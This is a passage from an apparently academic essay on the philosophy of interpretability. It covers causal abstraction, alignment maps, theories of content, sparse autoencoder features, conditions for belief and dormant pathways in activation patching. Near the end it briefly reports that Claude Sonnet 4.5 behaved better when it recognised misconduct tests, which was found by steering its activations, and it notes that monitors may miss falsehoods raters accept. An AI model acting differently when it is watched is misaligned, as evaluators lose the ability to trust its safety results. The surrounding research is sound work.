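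A slightly different algorithm does better, with an IIA of 100%. Its variable is 1 if the two shapes are the same *or* are a hexagon followed by an octagon. On the strict definition, the network implements this algorithm. According to this algorithm, the state was correct, but the algorithm is the wrong one for the task. We can reinterpret any mistake this way by writing the exception into the algorithm. So anyone who wants to say that the network got something wrong has to prefer a simpler algorithm to a more exact one.

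Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this and suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. It may predict the network's behaviour better in new cases. Or the larger system that the network belongs to may treat the network's wrong answers as errors and correct them, so that the network tends to move towards the simple algorithm as an ideal. The second reason depends on something beyond the network's present causal structure.

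The first reason stays closer to the original idea, but it has no rule for trading simplicity against accuracy. With one exception in 400 pairs, it is easy to say that the state tracks "same shape" and that the exception is an error. If the network confused 100 of the 400, "same shape" would be a poor account of what the state tracks. The view doesn't specify how many exceptions there must be before they count as part of the content rather than as errors.

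### A match for every algorithm

A more serious objection concerns the alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that solves the same-or-different task using two variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, but nothing in the circuit uses it. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D₂.

An alignment map can set B₁ equal to D₁, and set B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so the map correctly gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. Patching in B₁ = 0 from the other run makes both variables 0. Inverting the map then sets D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1, because B₂ = 0 means that D₁ and D₂ differ, and the circuit outputs "yes". The algorithm also predicts "yes", and the same procedure works for every other patch.

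The alignment map compares B₁ with B₂ while converting the coordinates and converting them back. The circuit does not make this comparison, even though it passes this test for making it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen on a grand scale. If alignment maps can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves the task, given five assumptions:

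- The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
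- The network gives the right output for every input.

Pimentel and colleagues needed the second assumption to show that BERT's activations hold as much information as the raw sentence. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost certainly satisfy it before training, if we treat their activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail, since some networks can't produce every output as their top answer, but it seems to hold for language models in practice.

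The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because there are only countably many inputs, the map can recode the activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. In the same-or-different task, we could number the inputs by reading them as binary numbers, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (1, 0, 0, 0) is 8. If a layer has two coordinates, one for B₁ and one spare, the map turns the first input's activation into (13, 13) and the second's into (8, 8).

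A patch to B₁ then gives (8, 13). No unpatched run produces this combination, so the reverse map can send it to any activation. The combination also identifies both inputs, which determine that the algorithm would answer "yes". It is then enough to find an activation from which the network answers "yes" and define the reverse map to send (8, 13) there.

Small changes to one of these activations leave the network's answer the same, so each answer has uncountably many of them. Only countably many combinations need an activation, so each can have its own, which keeps the map reversible.

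The finished map is a giant lookup table. Building it requires knowing the algorithm's answer for every possible patch and which activations make the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues themselves call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Maps that people can learn

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. Instead of a rotation, they used small reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. They first repeated the same-or-different experiment. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. That drop seemed to show where the network keeps its judgements of sameness. With non-linear maps, IIA was almost perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence of where those judgements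 are kept.

They then applied the non-linear maps to untrained networks with random weights. IIA was still above 80%, even though these networks performed the task no better than chance.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical text introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as here, or ABAB. The algorithm picks the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. Switching the variable from ABBA to ABAB should therefore make the model predict "Kristi".

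IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The maps also worked well on the two smallest models after training, although these models never learned the task.

Results for the 410-million-parameter model at different stages of training are more encouraging:

| Alignment map | IIA as training proceeds |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Almost perfect throughout, including before training |
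| Non-linear, 4 layers | High for most of training, with a dip around step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own performance |

The model began to get the task right at around step 3,000. Training evidently changes the activations so that a simpler map can succeed. We can therefore learn very little from a high IIA alone, but we can learn something from it if the map is simple and the same map failed on the network before training. This comparison works much like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already made a similar check in 2023 and found that, on random networks, their rotations did no better than guessing unless the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

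We can also rule out the untrained networks more simply. Patching an input with itself changes nothing, whatever the map, because the map and its reverse cancel out. *Causal Abstraction* points out that IIA on such patches is the network's ordinary accuracy. An untrained Pythia model would fail on these patches. The matching condition covers runs without any intervention, so an untrained model doesn't implement the algorithm even if it scores 100% on patches between different sentences.

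This check doesn't weaken the theorem, though, because the theorem is about networks that solve the task. Every self-patch succeeds in those networks, so the choice between algorithms depends entirely on other patches, which a flexible enough map can always make succeed.

The exception was a rival algorithm for the same-or-different task that stores the identity of the first object. It stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps. Since the network's activations seem to preserve that identity, Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough. Either way, the theorem allows much more than current methods can find.

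### Putnam, Searle and the rock

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an objection of this kind long before anyone tried to interpret large neural networks. They were attacking a simple theory that says a physical object runs a program if its states correspond to the program's states and occur in the same order.

Suppose a program goes through the states P, Q, P, and a rock warming in the sun goes through three slightly different physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states P and its second Q, then according to the theory, the rock has run the program. We could do the same for almost any object and any program, so the theory makes "running a program" an uninformative description.

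The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the theory had left out causation. A computer running the program would also have followed it correctly if it had started in Q, whereas the labels on the rock don't specify what the rock would have done. Chalmers also required each part of a program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object. Causal abstraction makes both requirements precise.

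Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the old argument about the rock. A network under one of these elaborate alignment maps passes the causal test that the rock failed, because every intervention has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

This is a more serious problem for a theory of content than for a theory of computation. If a state gets its content from its role in an algorithm the network implements, and the network implements every algorithm for its task, then the network has states that represent sameness of shape, the identity of the first object, and anything else that some roundabout solution might compute along the way. We would learn nothing specific about this network from the claim that it represents one of them.

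### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply is to permit only linear maps, such as rotations. Neither the lookup table in the proof nor the map for the odd circuit is anything like a rotation. Linear maps were also enough to find the judgements of sameness in the first layer of a trained network. As with linear decoders in neuroscience, later parts of the system could plausibly read what these maps find.

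Restricting DAS to linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and whether they do is part of what researchers want to find out. If DAS with linear maps fails, the network may not implement the algorithm, or it may implement it with a variable that isn't encoded linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. They knew of no clear case of a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find one.

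Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. We may miss what is there if we use only linear maps, but we can find anything if we leave the maps unrestricted. They know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and point out that researchers never settled the same question about probes. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding. They admit that they find the linear hypothesis attractive for the Pythia model, because the linear map's success tracked the model's own, but say they can't turn this intuition into an argument.

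Linear maps can also give misleading results. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in *Parasite Features* (2026) that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions into a feature that the network doesn't have.

Another restriction would forbid maps from mixing the parts of the network that stand for different variables. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from a representation whose coordinates already fall into blocks, one for each concept. They find that a reversible change of coordinates can recode the values within each block in any way, and then reorder the coordinates, and every concept will still be tied to a single block, so that fixing the block fixes the concept.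 Any other reversible change breaks this tie in at least one case.

The map for the odd circuit is suspicious because it computes B₂ from D₁ and D₂ together. Fixing B₁ at 0 therefore fixes part of the circuit and also gives D₂ a new rule, under which D₂ indicates whether the second pair differs.

As a general rule, however, the restriction is either too strict or incomplete. If each neuron is its own block, it rules out the 20-degree rotation, which seems a legitimate way to find the two inputs. If blocks can be larger, someone has to specify them before applying the rule. Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks as given, which is reasonable for their question but leaves open how to choose them.

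Geiger, Harding and Icard explain things by saying what would happen under interventions. Even the strangest map meets that standard, because it specifies exactly how to intervene on the network to get the result that the algorithm predicts. To reject such a map as unnatural, we need some other standard of explanation.

### Accepting weak implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply differently. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if any map at all produces a match, and they treat the theorem as a harmless result about a deliberately minimal notion of implementation. The proof is also useful, since it gives in principle a recipe for controlling the network in terms of any algorithm we like. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains something.

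We see a small sample of a system's behaviour, they say, and almost always want to know what it will do elsewhere or after more training. An algorithm is explanatory if it helps us predict this. If we wanted only to explain how one fixed network responds to one fixed list of inputs, it would be hard to ask for more than a match.

Their example is a child who has solved the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the general algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also be able to solve the task with shapes and arrows, because information about the arrows only has to reach the state that plays the part of B₂. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state only ever represented, at best, sameness within some narrower range.

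A lookup table gives no such guidance, because it has useful entries only for the inputs its maker considered. Similarly, when Sutter and colleagues learned a map for the Juana-and-Kristi task using one set of names and tested it on different names, IIA was low.

There is some evidence that better-behaved maps do help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which researchers used linear maps to locate the variables a language model uses for a task. The researchers then predicted how the model would handle variations on the task, and their predictions were more successful than those made with other methods. In a task about whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, one variation might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The model tended to answer correctly when it had fitted the new input into the algorithm it already used.

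This reply handles the hexagon and the octagon quite well. The descriptions "same shape" and "same shape, or a hexagon followed by an octagon" fit the known cases almost equally well, but they lead to different predictions about how the network will behave as it keeps learning. If further training removes the exception, the simpler description predicted better. If the exception survives and spreads to other pairs of similar shapes, neither description was right, and we should look for one that includes similarity.

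Testing on held-out data alone isn't enough to show that a map generalises. Sutter and colleagues measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on examples they hadn't used to learn their maps, and still got 100% on untrained language models, because the map had learned a pattern that carried over to new sentences with familiar names. Researchers therefore have to decide which new inputs a map should handle, and a good test needs to separate a trained network from an untrained one.

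The reply also makes explanation depend on what we want to predict. Someone who will only use the network on 20 shapes has no reason to care how it treats other shapes, and for that person a strange algorithm may explain the network as well as the natural one. It would be odd if the network's states meant something different for a user with wider interests. One could say that the content stays the same and only our reasons for talking about it vary, but then something other than successful explanation has to determine the content.

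The problem is most serious for the original idea that a state gets its content from its causal role, which we identify from the algorithm the system implements. Once every algorithm for the task counts as implemented, we can't use implementation to decide which content a state has, and have to rely on generalisation and on how the system learns. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that representations "understood purely through their causal role" are not enough to explain behaviour we haven't yet observed.

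## The view that content needs more than causal role

If causal role doesn't settle what a state means, its meaning may depend on its history, or what evolution or training shaped it to do. It may also depend on the rest of the system, because on some theories no state has a meaning on its own. Some philosophers set standards that a state must meet to count as a belief, and others doubt that internal states are the right place to start.

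### The frog and the fly

When a fly passes a frog, it causes a state in the frog's brain that makes the frog snap. Sometimes a bee causes the same state. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the frog to show that a theory of content needs more than the information a state carries and how the system uses it. Probing the state or intervening on it would give the same results whether the state meant "fly" or "fly or bee".

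Function-based theories, also known as teleosemantics, try to solve this by asking what the state is for. The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that has stopped pumping still has that function, which is why we can say that something has gone wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, takes this account from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. By the same reasoning, if natural selection kept the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state means "fly", and it is false when a bee causes it.

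This changes how a researcher should read a list of inputs that activate a direction. Suppose a direction in an image model responds to horses and sometimes to cows at night. It might have two meanings or, as noted in the dialogue, it might mean only "horse" and sometimes be wrong. To decide, we would have to know what training optimised the direction to do, as well as what it does now.

But there is often more than one way to describe what selection favoured. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's account of toads, which have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with this state caught more flies. Neander thinks the state represents objects of that kind, so a toad that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly and is just unlucky. Someone more interested in what the toad gains by snapping could say that the state means "food", in which case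 the toad has misrepresented the pellet. In the toad's usual surroundings, small, dark, moving objects tend to be food, so selection favoured responding to both. Fodor objected to function-based theories on these grounds, complaining that functions leave content indeterminate, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports.

We can sometimes do better with a network than with the toad, because the network's developers can keep the training data. The first number in the toy network for film reviews might mean that a review is favourable, or only that it contains words of praise. If the training data included sarcastic reviews, which contain words of praise without being favourable, we can check which of the two properties training rewarded. If the data included no sarcasm, we have the same problem as with the toad.

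On a historical theory of content, a network's history matters even when it makes no difference to how the network works now. Philosophers discuss this with the case of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by accident. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the weights of Othello-GPT. Every probe and every intervention on its board state would work as before, but on a strictly historical theory the network's states would represent nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that Nicholas Shea accepts something close to this, since he thinks a new Swampman would not immediately have settled contents. Nobody gets networks this way, so the case causes no practical problem. But if Shea is right, tests on a finished network are not enough to establish what its states represent.

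### What training selects for

Networks didn't evolve, so a theory that allowed only natural selection to create functions would hardly apply to them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to create functions too, because weights that reduce the network's error persist, much as useful traits do. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights in a direction that lowers the error. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes make it clear what the goal is and what counts as failing to reach it.

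A language model's training has more than one goal, however. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Millière and Buckner think this strongly favors internal states that track grammar, because a model that loses track of a sentence's subject will often predict the wrong verb. Philosophers disagree about whether pretraining can also give states the function of tracking the world that the text describes. Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that it can, because the prediction task involves only language.

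Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means to predicting text. A model continuing a physics textbook will do better if it has some grasp of physics. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this with human evolution, which selected for leaving more descendants and, as a by-product, produced people who track the truth about many things. Millière and Buckner similarly object that people who say language models only predict tokens mistake the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what it does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that calling a model a token predictor already goes beyond the bare mechanism, since one could also say that it only crunches numbers.

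In later tuning, people compare the model's answers, and training favours whatever produces the answers they prefer. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this stage can give the model's internal states the function of representing the world, because it rewards factual accuracy. If they are right, a model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent things outside language. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they also think some prompts supply a standard of correctness beyond next-token prediction.

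The sarcastic review "Wonderful, two hours I will never get back" shows how much depends on the choice of standard. Suppose sarcastic reviewers usually stay sarcastic to the end, so that "great" does follow "Overall, the film was".

| What sets the standard | The right next word | Is "great" a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on reviews | The word the reviewer wrote, "great" | No |
| Tuning that rewards the reviewer's real opinion | "terrible" | Yes |
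| A prompt with examples that pair sarcastic reviews with "terrible" | "terrible" | Yes, for this prompt |

Learning a task from a prompt is the hardest case for a function-based theory. The model's weights don't change, so nothing selects some internal states over others. The prompt might set a standard for the answer without giving any state a new function. A defender could reply that training selected a general ability to learn from examples, and that this ability gives states their functions in the present task. Similarly, a photocopier's function is to copy, so each copy is supposed to match its original, even if the designers never saw that original.

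### Wrong by its own lights

One of the speakers in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* doubts that a language model misrepresents anything when it writes a falsehood. If it writes that the Earth is flat, we can call the sentence false, as we can with a false sentence in Wikipedia, but we supply the standard. A theory of content should explain how a state can be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter. By its own lights, the model seems to be predicting text well. For example, if the text so far comes from a flat-Earth forum, "the Earth is flat" may be an excellent prediction.

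This is a good objection to treating every false output as a sign of a false internal state, because the model may have correctly represented what the forum writer believes. But it doesn't show that the model's states can never be wrong. If the model represented the forum as a geography textbook, it would predict badly, and bad predictions are errors by the standard of pretraining.

A commenter on the dialogue would explain error through predictions alone, without any history of selection. Someone who mistakes a cow at night for a horse expects to see a horse when they point a torch at it, and is wrong. If they expected a horse or a cow with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" would fairly describe what their state meant. This account suits language models, whose predictions we can easily check. But a bad prediction may have many causes, so we would still need something like Harding's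 "correct" intervention to find out which state caused it.

After a model is tuned on human ratings, a false answer can be a mistake by the standard used to train it. But raters can only reward answers that seem true to them. Training may have kept a state because it tracked truth or because it tracked what raters would accept, and the two differ only where the raters are wrong. A monitor that reads a state of the second kind would miss the falsehoods that people find convincing.

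### Interpreting a whole system at once

Function-based theories usually assign content to one state at a time. Holists think we have to interpret many states together. Suppose an assistant tells a user that her screenplay is wonderful. The assistant may judge the screenplay good and aim to be honest, or judge it bad and aim to please. We can't infer the judgement from the behaviour without assuming something about the aim, or vice versa.

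The philosopher David Lewis called this task "radical interpretation" in 1974. We know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out from them what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Donald Davidson, to whom Lewis was replying, had allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Both used a principle of charity to narrow the possibilities. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that most of the subject's beliefs are true, while Lewis's interpreter also expects the subject to make the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training.

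Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's idea to AI. His interpreter knows a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. From these, the interpreter has to work out the network's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Finding concepts in the network isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents a war, we also need to know whether it believes the war has happened or has the war as a goal.

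Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's attitudes as it runs. The log of a chess program might show the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He acknowledges that nobody has a theory complete enough to produce such logs reliably. Theories based on what causes a state work fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on what a state causes handle abstract concepts better but often don't determine exactly what the state represents.

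Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a single fact in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when it had to continue "Rome has a tower called". We would expect someone who believed that the tower was in Rome to do both. Because the edit changed only some of what the belief would normally affect, a holist would hesitate to say that the model had acquired the belief.

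Even a complete description of a network might not be enough to determine what it represents. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and seas looks and behaves like water but is not H₂O. He argued that when people there say "water", they refer to their liquid and not to ours. If Putnam is right, two networks with identical weights and activations could represent different things because they learned from text about different liquids. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for content that depends only on the system itself, such as "the clear liquid around here". He thinks that for interpretability, the second option usually loses little.

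### Are sparse autoencoder features units of meaning?

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each of a network's activations from a few features in a large learned set. Chalmers warns that a feature need not stand for a concept, even though the set seems to offer a list of the network's concepts. He discusses a sparse autoencoder from 2024 with 34 million features, of which only about 100 are active at a time. One feature responds to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Anthropic's model Claude talk about the bridge obsessively. Another is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

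Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether such features could be the basic units of word meaning. The meaning of "king" might then combine masculine, royal, leader and head of a family, each to some degree. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the network might remove "ferocious" from its representation of "lion" and add "cuddly".

Adding up the features gives back the activation, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that this doesn't show the features are parts of meanings. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many of the strips would be identical, and we could use the same strip to rebuild many different words. But the strips would tell us nothing about what the words mean. Unlike the strips, many features make sense to people, so the question is whether they make sense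 as parts of meanings.

Grindrod examines the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. In a very small language model, only four features contributed noticeably to the activation for this word. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to first-person text about the passing of time, and one to verbs that go with parts of the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well. But the "grow" feature has nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the word hardly breaks down into anything simpler. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean, which should have favoured the view he is criticising.

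Larger autoencoders can learn features that are even further from basic units. Training penalises an autoencoder for having many features active at once. A small one might learn "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", and need two of these features for a blue square. A larger one can reduce the penalty by learning six features, one for each combination of shape and colour. An autoencoder with a feature for the name Lily may also learn a feature for women's names *except* Lily. Newer designs push some features to be more general, but even the most general group in Grindrod's sample from one such autoencoder included features for database operations and for a technique of compiling code.

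Grindrod concludes that features are compatible with holism about word meaning. In his version of holism, words get their meanings from their similarities to other words, and a model captures these similarities by placing similar words close together. Two models can place the words quite differently and still capture the same meanings, as long as each word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Features then belong in this network of similarities alongside the words, rather than being more basic than them.

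His case against basic units is convincing for the autoencoders he examines, but it gives only limited support to holism. He himself notes that a flat list of separately labelled features looks more like atomism, the view that each item has its meaning independently of the others. Similarities between items also don't determine what the items refer to, because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, different sets of things can stand in the same relations. If we turn a colour wheel by 90 degrees and leave the labels in place, the distances between colours stay the same, but each label now refers to a different colour.

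A feature can represent something without being a basic unit of meaning. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is the real one. Similarly, "blue square" may be the right feature for explaining one output, and "blue" and "square" the right ones for explaining another.

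### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a language model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to determine what it writes. They propose four conditions for calling such an internal state a belief, and a state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. The state should be right about most of the questions on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. This requirement is related to the principle of charity, and we impose it because beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. But we can test accuracy only on questions with settled answers, which excludes questions such as whether humans have free will. Where the answers are settled, truth also tends to correlate with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Some probes that seemed to detect truth failed once the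 test sentences included negations.

Coherence, the second condition, requires the state to treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup", and to treat their negations in the opposite way. We can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model that confidently rejected both answers would be incoherent. But other properties also meet this condition, such as being true in some imaginary world.

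The third condition, uniformity, requires one method of reading the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If it does, researchers can check the method on known facts and then use it where they don't know the answer.

The fourth is use. Suppose researchers push a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and then ask the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the state was working as a belief. Use is generally harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but would act on them differently.

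Herrmann and Levinstein don't need Harding's separate condition that misrepresentation be possible, since a state that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one wrongly. They want to first establish that a method finds true beliefs, then use it to look for systematic false ones.

Uniformity is the most debatable of the four conditions on belief. It depends partly on what people can read from a model, and Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic. They grant that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of truth. So if a probe fails this test, the reason may be a limitation of the probe rather than a lack of beliefs in the model.

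### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a state might do well on all four conditions and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer can accept her client's innocence throughout the trial and doubt it at home. Acceptances guide behaviour, fit together reasonably well, can concern any subject and are often true.

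Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptances also depend on what is at stake. Someone might accept that a mushroom is edible when answering a quiz but not when about to eat it, even though they have learned nothing new. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't detect this difference, because the stakes don't vary across the list. Friedman and Duede think that designing data to detect it would be a research project in itself.

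Friedman and Duede have a similar worry about intentions. When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on the last word in advance, but a rival word may still influence how it writes the line. This might mean that the model hasn't committed to its choice, or that it has committed but kept a backup. Friedman and Duede point out that people with firm intentions also keep a Plan B in mind, and that it often affects how they carry out Plan A. We can't tell which description fits the model by looking at the two candidate words in isolation.

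They therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour in a wide range of settings, varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. One of their examples is research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied these fish using electrical signals that covered the whole animal, then realised from watching the fish hunt that signals from prey are much narrower. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

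Friedman and Duede don't dismiss internal methods, but they deny that these provide even the largest part of an account of what a network represents. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein had argued for giving internal evidence more weight than behaviour. We can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings, and Herrmann and Levinstein thought its behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. By contrast, researchers can read any of its activations, change it, and run the model again from the same starting point. This argument from internal access is as strong as it was in 2024, but the argument from limited behaviour is weaker, because models now use tools, write software and send emails, which gives researchers much more behaviour to study.

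Defenders of internal evidence can also make a better argument now, that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Friedman and Duede mention this problem. Varying the setting doesn't solve it if the model recognises every setting as a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect record in Anthropic's misconduct tests made it look safer than it was, and researchers discovered this only by steering its activations.

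Williams and colleagues argue that internal and behavioural evidence depend on each other. Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour on a task doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. But we can only understand what an internal part contributes by looking at its effects on behaviour.

Researchers could combine the two to separate belief from acceptance. Suppose an agent must decide whether to delete a file that may have a backup. Researchers could make the evidence for the backup weak or strong, independently make the file trivial or vital, and run a probe for "there is a backup" in all four situations. If the score rose with the evidence but didn't depend on the file's importance, the state would look like a belief. If the score fell for vital files with the evidence unchanged, the state would look more like an acceptance. Vital files might also differ from trivial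 ones in topic, so the researchers would need to vary topic separately from importance, for example by including unimportant hospital records and irreplaceable holiday photos.

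## Whether a successful intervention shows what the network itself does

A probe for "there is a backup" would show what the agent's state responds to, but not whether the agent acts on that state. To find out, the researchers would have to change the state and see whether the agent then deletes the file. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that the agent normally decides this way, because the changed state might produce the deletion by a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

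The risk is greatest when researchers train the intervention itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a patch to produce the predicted output, so if an unused route produces that output more strongly than the normal one, the search is likely to settle on the unused route.

### Dormant pathways

A patch along a direction works only if the two inputs have different scores along it and the later layers respond to changes along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated components, one that separates the inputs but affects nothing later in the network, and another that could affect the output but is normally dormant because it has the same value for both inputs.

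Their smallest example is a network that outputs its input. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ normally determines the output, since the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in the state from a run on 5, which is (5, 0, 5), along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The patch raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each, which is half the difference in h₁ between the two runs. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would also have given 5, so we can't tell from the output that the patch took its information from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and wrote it to h₂, which is normally 0.

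Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research had traced how it does this. Attention heads move information between token positions. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to pick out the other name. An MLP between the two groups, a block of 3,072 hidden units, seemed to contribute little.

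The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
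| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the component that later parts read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a component of the learned direction that no later part of the network reads. Patching the whole MLP state slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name, so the network doesn't normally send the signal this way. In the residual stream, the effect remains after the unread component is removed, counting only the three main heads as readers. The direction learned there is also close to the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names. DAS can therefore find a direction that the network uses.

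The MLP result isn't due to memorised examples, because the test sentences had new names, objects and wording. The researchers could find a more effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the patch didn't need anything the network had learned in that block. They got similar results for facts, where patching one direction in an MLP could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP state had a negligible effect. This helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

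Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, replied in 2024 that using such directions is not necessarily a fault. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, a genuine representation built by earlier layers may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an ignored component doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, quote the reply as calling such cases, if substantiated, "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

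The three-unit network gives this reply some support, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. We can rotate its axes so that the suspicious diagonal carries the whole signal and the other two become an unread direction and a dormant one. The mathematics alone therefore gives no reason to prefer h₃. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

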